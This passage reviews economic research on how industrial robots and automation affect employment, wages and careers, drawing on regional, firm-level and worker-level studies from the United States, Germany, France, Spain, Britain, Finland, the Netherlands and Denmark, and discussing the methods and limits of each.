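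To test whether trouble in the car industry explains the effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effect of robots in car plants separately from the effect in all other industries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered employment by 0.46 percentage points in the case of car-industry robots and 0.37 points in the case of other robots, a difference well within the margin of error. They still find the effect when they drop the ten most exposed zones, or allow for competition from German, Japanese and South Korean exporters. Trouble in the car industry is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate for other industries is less precise.

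The federation also left about 30% of robots unclassified by industry, and its industry figures for the United States begin only in 2004. Acemoglu and Restrepo so scaled up the growth between 2004 and 2007 to cover the whole period, and another way of filling the gap gave almost the same answer.

### Germany: fewer factory jobs, more service jobs

Germany has long used many more robots per worker than the United States, so it should show larger losses if the American result holds everywhere. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same design to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. Its data come from social security records, which cover almost all private-sector employees and track them from job to job. It used robot growth in seven other European countries as the instrument.

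A study of Germany found that each additional robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs. The estimate is 2.0 without an adjustment for investment in computers, and an earlier version of the study, *German Robots*, also estimated a loss of two jobs. Other sectors gained about two jobs per robot, so total employment did not fall in the counties exposed to robots.

A loss of jobs in manufacturing and a gain elsewhere is plausible, but the exact figures are uncertain. Counties with similar industries tend to have good and bad years together, so they aren't fully independent observations. When Dauth and colleagues allow for this, the two estimates are each only about 1.6 times their standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance.

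In Germany, unlike in the United States, exports to China and Eastern Europe grew strongly along with imports. Adjusting for net exports raises the estimated loss per robot slightly, from 1.8 jobs to 2.0. Trade therefore does not explain the loss of factory jobs in Germany either.

Most of the new jobs were in business services, which firms buy from other firms and which include computing, cleaning and security. A factory that automates may well need more of these services, but it may also have handed existing work, such as cleaning, to contractors. Dauth and colleagues think automation could conceivably speed up such outsourcing, but their data can't show how much of the gain in service jobs outsourcing explains.

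The main contrast with the United States is in local services, which shrank there but grew in Germany. One likely reason is that robots didn't lead to mass layoffs in Germany, so families near the plants kept their incomes and went on spending. Factory losses were closer if about a third of the six American jobs lost per robot were in manufacturing. That would be roughly two factory jobs per robot, not far from the German figure, though Dauth and colleagues describe the German displacement as about half the American.

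### Who lost the German factory jobs

Dauth and colleagues divide the fall in manufacturing employment into parts, using the social security records to see where the factory workers of 2014 were in 1994. Each figure in the table is the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of all jobs in the county in 1994.

| Situation in 1994 of people in local factory jobs in 2014 | Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers |
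|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.17 |
| At another manufacturing plant | −0.25 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 |
| Outside manufacturing, same region | −0.05 |
| In another region | 0.00 |
| Not employed | −0.09 |
| **Total** | **−0.47** |

In counties more exposed to robots, more factory workers were still at their original plant twenty years later. But those who left had more trouble finding another factory job, which slightly outweighed this gain. Existing factory workers account for less than a fifth of the total loss of factory jobs. Most of the loss came from people who never got factory jobs, especially young people who started work after 1994.

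About three-quarters of the increase in workers staying at their plants came from plants moving them to different occupations. The new occupations usually paid more and involved less routine work. This supports the claim that firms can retrain factory workers and move them into better jobs, at least for those who stay.

It is harder to say whether young people ended up worse off. In exposed counties, more of them started work in services, and more took university degrees instead of apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think the long-term effect on them might even be positive, though school leavers who wanted a factory apprenticeship rather than a degree may still be worse off.

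Labour institutions such as unions may explain part of the German result. Workers' tendency to stay at their plants was about twice as strong in areas with high union membership as in areas with low membership, and the total loss of factory jobs was about a third as large. Both estimates of total job losses are imprecise, and strongly unionised areas may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that firms keep workers partly because dismissing them is difficult or expensive.

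The German counties most exposed to robots are Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have large plants. Robots reduced factory jobs by similar amounts in the car industry and in other industries, but the growth in service jobs came mainly from robots in car plants. Service jobs therefore helped offset the losses in car towns, but a town that makes plastics or household appliances may have lost factory jobs without gaining as many in services.

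### Comparisons across European countries and industries

In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries rather than regions, using data on robot use in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Their instrumental variables rely on the fact that industries with more tasks suited to robots have more reason to adopt them. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, raising productivity by about 5% over the whole period. Robots also lowered the prices of the goods produced, as the productivity effect requires.

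Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, their summary of an earlier version that covered 14 industries, also reports higher wages and warns that robots may threaten middle-skilled workers too. Averages across rich countries could easily hide the contrast between Germany and the United States. They also leave out most local effects, such as a shop closing after a nearby factory cuts its staff.

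The same approach shows worse results for workers within the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American industries with more robots increased their output but employed fewer people and paid a smaller share of income to labour. They associate manufacturing's average increase of seven robots per thousand workers with a fall of about 6% in an industry's total wages. Because they had only 19 industries and no instrumental variable, they treat this result as mostly descriptive.

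*The impact of industrial robots on EU employment and wages* (Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler, 2018), a study for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, examined local labour markets in six countries that account for 85.5% of the European Union's robot market. Later papers cite it as evidence of local job losses, but it found no robust effect on wage growth. This combination is plausible where collective agreements set pay for whole industries, since employers there may adjust the number of workers before wages.

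Mammadov (2026) extended the Bruegel framework to AI, using data on 32 European countries and 18 industries from 1994 to 2019. Industries with more robots per worker had fewer routine jobs, but the link was weaker in industries more exposed to AI. This is weak evidence that AI protects factory jobs. The measure of AI exposure is fixed for each industry, so it reflects the kind of work done there rather than whether firms had adopted AI. The robot measure also divides by current employment, so cutting staff for any reason raises the number of robots per worker even if no robots are added. American and German researchers avoid this problem by using employment from before the robots arrived.

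Studies of Japan alone have found that robots increased employment, which would make it the most favourable case among the rich countries. However, Japan is difficult to compare with the others because, as Dauth and colleagues point out, a major reclassification changed which Japanese machines count as robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo left Japan out of their analysis for this reason. The Japanese findings show that job losses are not inevitable, but comparing Japan's jobs per robot directly with those of Germany or the United States would mean little.

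### Did the American effect turn positive?

*The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (Chung and Lee, 2023) studied the United States from 2005 to 2016. According to a summary by the think tank ITIF, it found that robots at first reduced employment and wages but later raised both, as firms and workers adjusted. Chung and Lee estimate that one robot added between 13 and 16 jobs. ITIF takes this as evidence that robots do not displace labour on balance.

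Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated effects for longer periods, and these estimates partly agree with Chung and Lee's. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers.

| Period | Employment (percentage points) | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 | −0.77% |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 | −1.13% |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 | −1.19% |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 | −1.60% |

Extending the period to 2014 makes the employment loss smaller, as expected if some jobs came back, but makes the wage loss larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that pay kept falling in exposed zones and that employers then rehired some people at the lower wages. Such a recovery would restore the number of jobs but lower their quality. Chung and Lee found that wages rose as well, which points instead to stronger demand for workers. Both could be right about employment, because the estimates for the longer periods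 include the earlier losses and could stay negative even if robots were adding jobs by the end.

A gain of 13 to 16 jobs per robot is hard to explain by the savings from the robot itself. The robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data cost roughly $44,000 to $88,000 each before installation, and the savings from one would not pay a dozen extra workers. Growth in the industries that bought robots is a more likely explanation.

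The car industry may again be an alternative explanation, because American car production collapsed in the recession of 2008 and 2009 and then recovered strongly. If Chung and Lee's measure of robots depends on car regions as heavily as Acemoglu and Restrepo's does, the collapse would make robots look harmful and the recovery would make them look beneficial, even if their true effect never changed. The later result is a good reason to doubt that each robot will always eliminate six jobs, but weaker evidence that robots have begun to create jobs.

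## Comparisons of factories that automate with those that do not

Regional studies use national figures to estimate where robots were installed, so they can't show what happens at a plant that buys a robot. Economists can now identify many of the firms that buy robots from surveys, customs records and tax files. In nearly every study that uses such data, firms that automate end up with more workers than similar firms that do not. Findings differ on whether competitors lose jobs as a result.

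### How an event study works

An event study compares adopters with similar non-adopters before and after the year of adoption. If a plant grows from 100 workers to 112 in the four years after it buys its first robot, while similar plants without robots grow from 100 to 104, the estimated effect is about 8%. This assumes that the adopter would have grown as much as the other plants if it had not bought the robot. Researchers test this assumption by checking whether the two groups were growing at the same rate before the purchase.

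Because plants adopt robots in different years, older methods sometimes compared a new adopter with a plant that had bought robots a few years earlier and was still growing as a result. This can make the effect of adoption look worse than it is, and can even make a gain look like a loss. Newer methods compare adopters only with plants whose employment has not yet been affected by buying robots.

The adopter may also affect the plants in the comparison group. If the adopter grows from 100 workers to 104 by taking orders from a rival that shrinks from 100 to 96, the event study will show a gain of about 8%, although their combined employment hasn't changed. Researchers therefore can't scale up an estimate for adopters to a whole industry without a separate estimate for their competitors.

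### Growing firms are likelier to buy robots

The main weakness of these comparisons is that firms choose when to automate. A manager with a full order book may buy a robot and hire ten people in the same year, and the robot would then appear to have created jobs that came from the orders. Acemoglu et al. (2025), who study robots in the Netherlands, point out that even before firms adopt robots, they are typically more productive than other firms and often growing at a different rate.

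Manufacturers that buy robots tend to be much larger than those that do not. In France, 12 of the 21 manufacturers with more than 5,000 workers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, compared with 37 of the 34,280 with ten workers or fewer. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020), which used a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016, found that exporters and firms with higher output and productivity were more likely to go on to adopt robots.

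Before any adjustment, the Spanish firms that adopted robots by 1998 had over 50% more jobs in 2016 than in 1998, while those that never used robots lost over 20% of theirs. To make the comparison fairer, Koch and colleagues followed each firm over time and gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled adopters in sales, growth, productivity and exports. With these adjustments, adopting robots raised employment by about 10% and output by 20% to 25% within about four years. (The survey asked about robots only every four years, so the true interval could be as long as seven years.) Employment of low-skilled and production workers did not fall, and adopters were no more likely than other firms to report collective dismissals.

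The adjustments may not remove all the pre-existing differences between firms that adopt robots and firms that don't. Even after adjustment, firms that would be using robots four years later already produced 5% to 7% more than comparable firms. That difference is within the margin of error, but it isn't small compared with the estimated effect.

### British plants after their first robot

Baksy and colleagues used a telephone survey of British factories that a publisher, the Mark Allen Group, conducts to sell marketing data. The survey covers about 80% of manufacturing employment. It records each factory's staff and machine tools and, in later years, whether the factory uses robots. Between 2005 and 2023, 4,355 factories began using CNC machine tools, and 1,826 began using robots in the years with robot data. Baksy and colleagues compared each group with factories in the same industry and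 year that had not adopted the technology, and adjusted for each factory's recent growth.

Plants that adopted their first robot employed 5% more people than the comparison plants that year and about 8% more four years later. For first machine tools, the gain grew from 5% to about 6%. Plants that already had machine tools and bought more gained about 9%, though they had been growing slightly faster than the comparison plants before the purchase. When Baksy and colleagues compared adopters only with plants that adopted later, which were probably more similar to them, the gains were slightly smaller.

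They doubt that a sudden rise in demand explains the results, because buying and installing such machines can take several quarters or even years. This argument is only partly convincing, because a firm that plans an expansion two years ahead can schedule the machines and the new staff to arrive together. The machines would then be part of the expansion rather than its cause.

The survey may also hide growth that came before the machines. Most sites answer at least once every three years, and the researchers fill gaps with a site's last known figures. If a plant hired people in one year and bought a robot in the next, a single interview could make the two changes appear simultaneous. This could account for part of the immediate 5% jump. Baksy and colleagues say they cannot justify a strictly causal reading.

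The task model predicts that automation lowers the share of production workers, since machines take over their tasks. Baksy and colleagues found no clear change after a plant's first machine tools or first robot. But after plants expanded their use of machine tools, the share fell by about 8 percentage points over six years. In a plant where 70 of 100 workers were in production, that fall and a 9% rise in employment would leave about 68 production workers out of 109. Production would lose about two jobs, and all the growth would be in engineering and design.

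Baksy and colleagues suggest that plants first fit new machines into existing routines and reorganise the work more thoroughly once they have experience. If so, studies that follow a plant for only a few years after it installs its first robot will miss some of the later effects on production workers.

### Finnish grants that similar firms won or lost

Ideally, researchers would assign machines to factories at random, and a grant programme in Finland came fairly close to this. *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) studies the programme's subsidies, which were partly funded by the European Union and helped small and medium-sized manufacturers buy robots, CNC tools, laser cutters and other equipment between 1994 and 2018. A typical grant was about €80,000 and paid for 15% to 35% of the purchase.

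All the applicants planned to invest, and officials had screened them before they applied. About 15% were still rejected, sometimes because the regional budget had run out or the firm had started the project too early. Hirvonen and colleagues trained software to estimate from the officials' written evaluations how likely each application was to succeed, then compared winners with losers whose applications had looked equally likely to succeed.

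Winning a grant raised employment by 23% and revenue by about 30% over the following five years. Winners and losers had followed similar trends before applying. Comparing only firms that applied removes much of the selection problem, because a wish to expand can't explain the difference between them. Some of the problem remains, since officials rejected some projects for being too small or unlikely to have much effect.

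The workforce grew, but Hirvonen and colleagues found no change in workers' average education, the share of production workers or the share of revenue paid to labour. Productivity did not change either, which suggests that most of these firms were not automating in the sense of the task model. In their applications, 74% of firms mentioned expansion and only 14% mentioned workforce-related reasons. A piston maker that the researchers visited had bought a robot and a CNC machine because its old equipment could not make the larger, lighter pistons that customers wanted. Demand for skills rose among the few firms that specifically aimed to automate.

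The study is therefore strong evidence that new machinery can add factory jobs, but weaker evidence about machines that replace workers. The firms it covers make specialised goods in small batches, and Hirvonen and colleagues warn that mass producers may use the same technology differently. The results also don't carry over easily to industrial AI, because in a broader sample of Finnish manufacturers, spending on software and computers was much more clearly associated with a more educated workforce than spending on machinery was.

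### Jobs lost at competitors in France, Spain and the United States

The French study of robots shows how employment can rise at firms that adopt robots but fall across the industry. Acemoglu and colleagues used customs records, tax files, a government survey and suppliers' client lists to identify 598 firms that bought robots between 2010 and 2015, out of 55,390 manufacturers. These firms made up 1% of the manufacturers but employed about 20% of the workers.

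Hours worked at adopters rose by 10.9% relative to firms in the same industry and local area that started with similar size and productivity. The gain is 5.4% when firms are weighted by their number of workers. The share of value added that adopters paid to workers was 4.3 percentage points lower, and production workers' share of employment fell by 1.6 points.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effect on competitors by measuring how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot adopters. Two firms might both mainly make metal parts, for instance, but if one also sells pumps, it also competes with pump makers that have robots. A firm's employment fell by 2.5% for every 10-percentage-point rise in robot adoption among its competitors.

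The total for the industry combines the two effects:

change in employment ≈ (0.20 × 3.5%) − (15.6 × 0.25%) = 0.7% − 3.9% = −3.2%

This version of the estimate describes a 20-point rise in robot use, meaning that firms with 20% of the workers bought robots. Those firms grew by 3.5%. Average exposure to competitors' robots was 15.6 points, and each point reduced employment by 0.25%.

The size of the loss is uncertain. In *Online Appendix for "Competing with Robots"*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo report industry job losses of 1.2% to 4.1%, depending on the method, and several of the underlying estimates are not statistically significant. The estimates also exclude jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries. In Dizikes's *Robots help some firms, even while workers across industries struggle* (2020), Acemoglu nevertheless calls the overall effect comparable to the national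 loss he and Restrepo estimate for the United States.

In Spain, competitors of firms that adopted robots also lost jobs. Koch and colleagues estimate that firms without robots lose about 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of their industry's sales rises from zero to half, and find weak evidence that more of these firms close. In *Robots and Work*, Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025) found that employment at US plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 rose by 15% compared with similar plants in the same industry and labour market, while non-adopters lost jobs. If the comparison group includes some of those non-adopters, part of the 15% reflects their losses rather than the adopters' growth.

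### Why competitors lose in some studies and gain in others

In Britain, by contrast, Baksy and colleagues found that four years after a plant adopted or added machine tools, employment at other plants in its industry was about 3% higher. The estimate for robots was also positive, but smaller and not statistically significant. When the use of either technology spread quickly through an industry, total employment generally rose or stayed about the same, though the size of the effect depends on how "quickly" is defined.

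A second French study, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), examined investment in modern equipment of all kinds between 1995 and 2017. Its instrumental variable uses firms' existing links to foreign machine makers. When one of these suppliers becomes more productive, its French customers get better or cheaper machines for reasons unrelated to demand for their own products. Investment raised employment at plants and firms, even for unskilled industrial workers, while wages did not change. As in the first French study, employment also rose across whole industries, but only where French producers faced competition from imports.

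| Study | Country and technology | Employment at adopters | Employment at competitors | Employment in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | France, robots | +10.9% (hours) | −2.5% per 10-point rise in rivals' adoption | −3.2% |
| Koch and colleagues | Spain, robots | about +10% | −10% when robot users reach half of sales | no estimate |
| Adrianto and colleagues | United States, robots | +15% | lower | no estimate |
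| Baksy and colleagues | Britain, robots | +8% | no clear effect | mostly higher |
| Baksy and colleagues | Britain, CNC tools | +6% | +3% | higher or little changed |
| Aghion and colleagues | France, all modern equipment | higher | lower | higher where imports compete |

The effect on competitors depends largely on where the adopter's new orders come from. If a French valve maker installs robots, cuts its prices and takes a large contract from a French competitor, the competitor probably loses more jobs than the adopter gains, because robots now do some of the work. If it takes the contract from a factory in Italy, French employment rises and the job losses are counted in Italy. If the lower price attracts customers who would not otherwise have bought valves, no competitor has to lose anything.

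Import competition therefore makes a national industry more like the single firm in the elasticity example, which could grow by undercutting its rivals. In the Cato Institute's *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation*, Aghion and colleagues argue that a country that restricts automation to protect jobs may lose them to foreign competitors. That reasoning works for one country, but countries can't all take jobs from each other at once. For employment to rise worldwide, buyers would have to buy more goods in total.

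Competitors at home can also benefit directly. Baksy and colleagues suggest that lower prices may enlarge the whole market, and that adopters may lack the capacity to serve all of it. Some plants in the same industry may supply the adopter or copy its methods. The British data don't show which of these explanations is right, or whether British plants won business from abroad.

The findings may differ partly because the studies cover different machines. Aghion and colleagues measure investment in equipment generally, much of which may help workers do their existing tasks or allow a plant to make new products. In the task model, such equipment raises employment more reliably than robots do. The broad measure may also explain why *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) finds higher employment and wages in French commuting zones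 with more investment, whereas both fell in American zones with more robots.

The methods also differ. In their main estimate, Acemoglu and colleagues compare firms within the same main industry, which removes any benefit that the whole industry shares, such as a larger market. Baksy and colleagues compare across industries and years, so their estimate includes those benefits but may also include the effects of other causes. For example, a surge in demand for aircraft parts could lead all the plants that make them to hire and some to buy machines. Baksy and colleagues find no sign that the plants that bought machines were growing faster beforehand, but that check can't rule out a surge that begins in the year of the purchase.

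The French losses don't depend entirely on this choice of method, since looser comparisons also find losses, though smaller ones. Robots probably reduce jobs at domestic competitors when firms mainly compete for the same customers. The British results are a good reason not to assume that this happens everywhere.

### Why plants automate

A firm's reason for buying a machine affects what happens to jobs afterwards. The Finnish firms mostly wanted to make better or different products, and their prices appear to have risen. French firms that adopted robots appear to have cut their export prices, as firms do when they automate to cut costs. The price data are noisy in both countries, but the contrast fits the different effects on labour's share of income, which fell in France and did not change in Finland.

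Higher wages are another reason to automate. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) linked confidential US Census Bureau records to customs data on robot imports from 1992 to 2021, and found that a 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8% relative to the average rate. If 100 out of 10,000 firms would otherwise have adopted robots, about 108 would do so with the higher minimum wage.

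States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, so the researchers also compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These firms share much the same local economy but face different minimum wages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs*, reports that the estimate hardly changed, at 8.4%, and describes similar findings from Turkey, China and Germany. In Germany, the plants most likely to respond to the 2015 national minimum wage were those with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs.

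The American sample consists of about 240,000 single-site manufacturing firms, so it leaves out large carmakers and other companies with several plants, which buy many of the robots. A firm counts as an adopter when it starts importing robots, so the count probably misses firms that buy from a foreign maker's American subsidiary or from a local installer. The result may also be weak evidence about well-paid factory work, because a minimum wage matters most to plants that pay close to it.

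Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that higher labour costs encourage automation, but they did not measure how employment changed after the robots arrived, including how many workers lost their jobs, whether they found others or what those paid.

Firms that buy robots because the minimum wage rose may not see the job gains found in the event studies. Suppose a robot does for $21 the work a person does for $20. The firm has no reason to buy it until a 10% rise in the minimum wage raises the person's cost to $22. The robot then saves the firm $1, but the work still costs $1 more than before the rise, so the firm has little room to cut its prices and attract the orders that let other adopters hire. In the task model, such "so-so" automation is close to the worst case for workers.

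## Individual workers followed through automation: pay, employment and careers

Dutch and Danish records follow the same people from year to year, so they show what happens to a firm's existing workers after it buys robots, which headcounts don't. In those records, automation tends to harm people whose tasks a machine can do and to benefit many of their colleagues. The estimated size of both effects depends heavily on whether researchers compare groups of workers or follow the same individuals over time.

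### Dutch workers at firms that bought robots

*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) links Dutch tax, trade and survey records from 2009 to 2020. Industrial robots have their own product code in trade records, so the researchers counted a firm as an adopter once its total robot imports exceeded about €2,500, the median in their data. This threshold is low, but import values exclude installation and programming, and other thresholds gave similar results. A firm that bought its robots from a Dutch dealer would count as a non-adopter. Only 218 of about 47,000 firms qualified as adopters, but they employed nearly 7% of the workers.

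Directly affected workers are those whose tasks the machine can do. No official record lists people's tasks, so Acemoglu and colleagues tried three definitions. The main one covers blue-collar workers in routine occupations, about a tenth of the workforce. The second covers workers in occupations whose titles name something robots do, such as welding, painting or assembly. The third covers workers with about ten years of schooling or less.

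Firms that adopted robots raised output by about 15% and total hours worked by 4%, relative to similar firms, while labour's share of their income fell by about 5 percentage points. These results are close to the French and Spanish ones. Average hourly pay rose by 2.5%, but it fell by 5.4% for directly affected workers and rose by 3.4% for everyone else.

### Why the pay effects shrink

Those two estimates compare groups of workers, but the groups at firms that adopt robots were already unusual. Suppose most firms pay engineers €30 an hour and assemblers €24, while one firm has always employed stronger engineers and pays them €32, with assemblers at the usual €24. The firm then buys robots, and nobody's pay changes. Researchers who compared its pay gap of €8 with the usual €6 would wrongly attribute the extra €2 to the robots. Comparing each engineer's pay before and after the purchase avoids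 this mistake.

The table shows what happened to the Dutch estimates when Acemoglu and colleagues made that change. The last column compares directly affected workers with colleagues at the same firm in the same year.

| Definition of directly affected workers | Their pay, groups compared | Their pay, same people compared | Others' pay, groups compared | Others' pay, same people compared | Their pay relative to colleagues |
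|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blue-collar workers | −5.4% | −0.8% | +3.4% | +1.5% | −2.3% |
| Occupations robots can replace | −6.1% | −1.4% | +3.2% | +1.4% | −2.6% |
| Low education | −6.9% | −1.3% | +4.9% | +1.8% | −3.4% |

The estimated gains shrink by about half, as Acemoglu and colleagues say of the estimates overall, but the main estimate of the loss shrinks by more than four-fifths, to about 1%, and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Firms that adopted robots already employed people with high earning potential in the jobs that robots don't do, and the researchers found little sign that these firms began to hire a different kind of person afterwards.

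Directly affected workers' pay fell relative to their colleagues' under all three definitions, so robots probably made pay within these firms less equal. This relative fall is much more certain than an absolute one, because the evidence that robots cut anyone's hourly pay outright is weak.

The true loss could still be larger than 1%. The pay estimates are based on hourly wages, so they leave out anyone who lost work altogether. The researchers also took occupations from surveys up to ten years old, so some people recorded as welders may have moved to other jobs long before robots were introduced. When the researchers used only recent surveys, the estimated fall in pay was 3% to 6%, but with a wider margin of error.

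After their firms adopted robots, directly affected workers also worked about 2.7% fewer hours, and other existing workers about 1.5% fewer. Total hours at these firms rose, so new recruits must have accounted for the growth. Directly affected workers were also about one percentage point less likely than their colleagues to remain employed. Acemoglu and colleagues think Dutch law, which makes dismissal difficult, limited the job losses. The combined changes in pay, hours and employment reduced directly affected workers' income by about 1.5% and raised the others' by about 1.5%. Women and workers aged 55 or over fared worse than average.

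Robots at one firm also affected pay at its competitors. A typical (one-standard-deviation) rise in competitors' use of robots raised hourly pay by about 3% for workers whose tasks robots can't do, even at firms with no robots, probably because firms adopting robots tried to hire the same engineers and technicians. At the firms facing this competition, workers whose tasks robots can do fell behind their colleagues in pay, though it is unclear whether their pay fell in absolute terms.

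Pay data for whole industries can show the opposite. Madoń (2024), in *The effects of automation on workers' wages*, studied 20 European countries from 2010 to 2018 and found that robots raised the pay of manual workers, including those in routine jobs, relative to the national median. In Eastern Europe, where foreign carmakers were building up whole industries, non-routine manual workers gained more than twice as much as in the West. But Madoń compared the median pay of each group, which rises if the lowest-paid members leave. The share of routine manual workers fell in Western Europe as robots spread, so the higher median may reflect lower-paid workers leaving rather than raises for those who stayed.

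### Who leaves a firm that automates

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) also used Dutch records but looked at every kind of automation, in all private industries except finance. Dutch firms report how much they pay outside specialists for automation, which includes warehouse systems, self-service checkouts and software for making decisions from data. The 2020 draft, which describes the method and results in most detail, covers 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016.

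Most firms spend little on automation in a normal year and occasionally a great deal. Bessen and colleagues define an automation event as a year in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, is at least three times its usual level. They follow people who had worked at the firm for at least three years beforehand, and compare them with people on similar pay in the same sector whose firms automated at least five years later. Both groups therefore work for firms that automate at some point, which matters because such firms grow about 2% a year faster than other firms.

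In the published version, established workers at automating firms lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings over five years. In the draft, the loss is 10%, or about €4,000, and grows from 1% of annual pay in the year the firm automated to 3% four years later. In that fourth year, 12.5% of the workers still at these firms left, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. Unemployment insurance and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings.

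The average loss of a tenth of a year's pay was probably closer to one worker in twenty losing two years' pay than to everyone losing a little, because daily pay hardly changed for people in work. Bessen and colleagues conclude that the loss came mainly from time without a job. Their figures don't fully support this, because the average worker spent only about 13 more days out of work over the five years, or roughly 5% of a working year. Some of the rest of the loss may have come from a fall in daily pay too small for the study to detect.

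Four years after the event, the share of established workers in early retirement was 0.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, which is few people but an 18% increase. Losses were larger for older workers, those with a mid-level education and those at smaller firms. Workers with less than three years at the firm had no losses on average, perhaps because they adapted more easily or because the firm had hired them with the new system in mind. Sudden large purchases of computers also caused no losses.

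These effects are much milder than those of a mass layoff. In *Automatic Reaction*, another version of the study, Bessen and colleagues note that automation displaces far fewer people, and more slowly. Multinationals may be an exception. *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms*, which uses a similar method, estimates that automation at multinationals led about 10% of established workers to leave in the first year and 24% by the fourth. About a third of workers at comparable firms left anyway.

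The two main Dutch studies seem to disagree. Acemoglu and colleagues find changes in hourly pay but little effect on employment, while Bessen and colleagues find the reverse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their data. Bessen and colleagues had no data on occupations, so pay rises for engineers and pay cuts for assemblers could cancel out in their average. Acemoglu and colleagues followed people for only one year after they became unemployed, so they would miss most of the losses from a long spell out of work. Only their study, which covers robots, is specifically about industrial firms. The broader study by Bessen and colleagues may be a better guide to software that takes over office tasks.

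### Production and technical workers in Denmark

In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2021) studied Danish firms and workers from 1995 to 2015. Danish firms buy nearly all their robots abroad, so customs records identify most adopters. About 70% of adopters bought robots in only one year, and they spent around $600,000 on average. Humlum matched each adopter with a firm in the same industry that had similar sales and spent a similar share of its wage bill on line workers.

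After adopting robots, Danish firms produced 20% more and spent 20% less on wages for production workers such as assemblers and welders. Their total wage bill still rose by 8% because they hired more technicians, engineers and researchers.

Humlum then built a model of the whole economy to estimate what wages would have been without robots. In this model, robots raised average real wages by 0.8%, but lowered them by 5.4% for production workers in manufacturing and raised them by 3.3% for technical workers. The last two figures cover everyone in those occupations, including people whose employers had no robots. The first Dutch estimates are almost identical but cover only people at firms that bought robots, so the similarity is largely a coincidence.

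In the model, production workers' wages fell less because some of them moved to other occupations, which reduced competition for the remaining production work. Humlum estimates that without such moves, production workers' wage loss would have been eight times as large. Older production workers lost most, because their skills were specific to their jobs and they had fewer years to benefit from learning a new one. Younger workers gained from the chance to move into technical work, even if they hadn't yet done so.

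These results depend on how accurately the model describes the ease with which workers switch jobs. Humlum estimated this from the moves Danish workers made, which is better than assuming it, but workers elsewhere may find it harder to switch. Humlum took some of the model's other values from other research, including an elasticity of demand of 4 for each firm's product.

Using US earnings records, Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026) found in *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* that people whose occupations later shrank by at least 25% earned about 5% less in total, although they worked slightly more quarters. The difference was much the same in Sweden and Norway. Occupations shrink for many reasons, including imports and changing tastes, so this difference does not isolate the effect of automation.

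### Career value and promotion

Workers who keep the same job at the same pay can still lose out if the job they would have moved up to disappears. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) measure this using "career value", the present value of the lifetime earnings a person can expect from an occupation in a particular place, including earnings from the occupations its workers tend to move to.

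Suppose an assembler earns $40,000 and has a 10% chance of becoming a supervisor on $60,000 next year. Expected pay next year is then $42,000. If the chance of promotion halves, expected pay falls to $41,000, even though the pay for each job is unchanged. Career value is the sum of expected pay over a working life, with less weight on later years.

Petrova and colleagues used more than 18 million American résumés posted online between 2000 and 2017 to estimate workers' chances of moving between occupations, then combined these with official wage data to calculate expected lifetime earnings. Between 2000 and 2016, wage growth added about $16,100 to the average, in 2000 dollars, but workers became less likely to move into better-paid occupations, which removed about $12,500 and left a gain of only about $3,600. Pinar Yildirim, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the losses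 often look like "a missing middle rung of the career ladder". In 2004, production workers often moved into management, engineering and other better-paid fields, but by 2016 such moves were noticeably rarer.

Petrova and colleagues estimated the effect of robots on career values using the same regional method as *Robots and Jobs*. One more robot per thousand workers lowered local career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and one-third from worse chances of moving up. The newest version, *Career Values and Labor Market Shocks*, revises the total loss to about 1.3%.

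Robots explain only part of the decline in promotion prospects. Each extra robot per thousand workers would account for about $1,100 (a third of $3,360), or roughly a tenth of the $12,500. The 2008 recession is another likely cause, since career values grew slightly before it and stagnated afterwards.

Workers with six to twenty years of experience lost the most. Those just starting out could still change direction, and the most senior were harder to replace. A blocked promotion in mid-career may also cost a worker more than the immediate difference in pay because, as Asriyan and colleagues point out, people learn in one job what they need for the next. Men's career values fell about one and a half times as much as women's. In regions with many robots, women were more likely than men to lose management positions, but also more likely to respond by getting more education.

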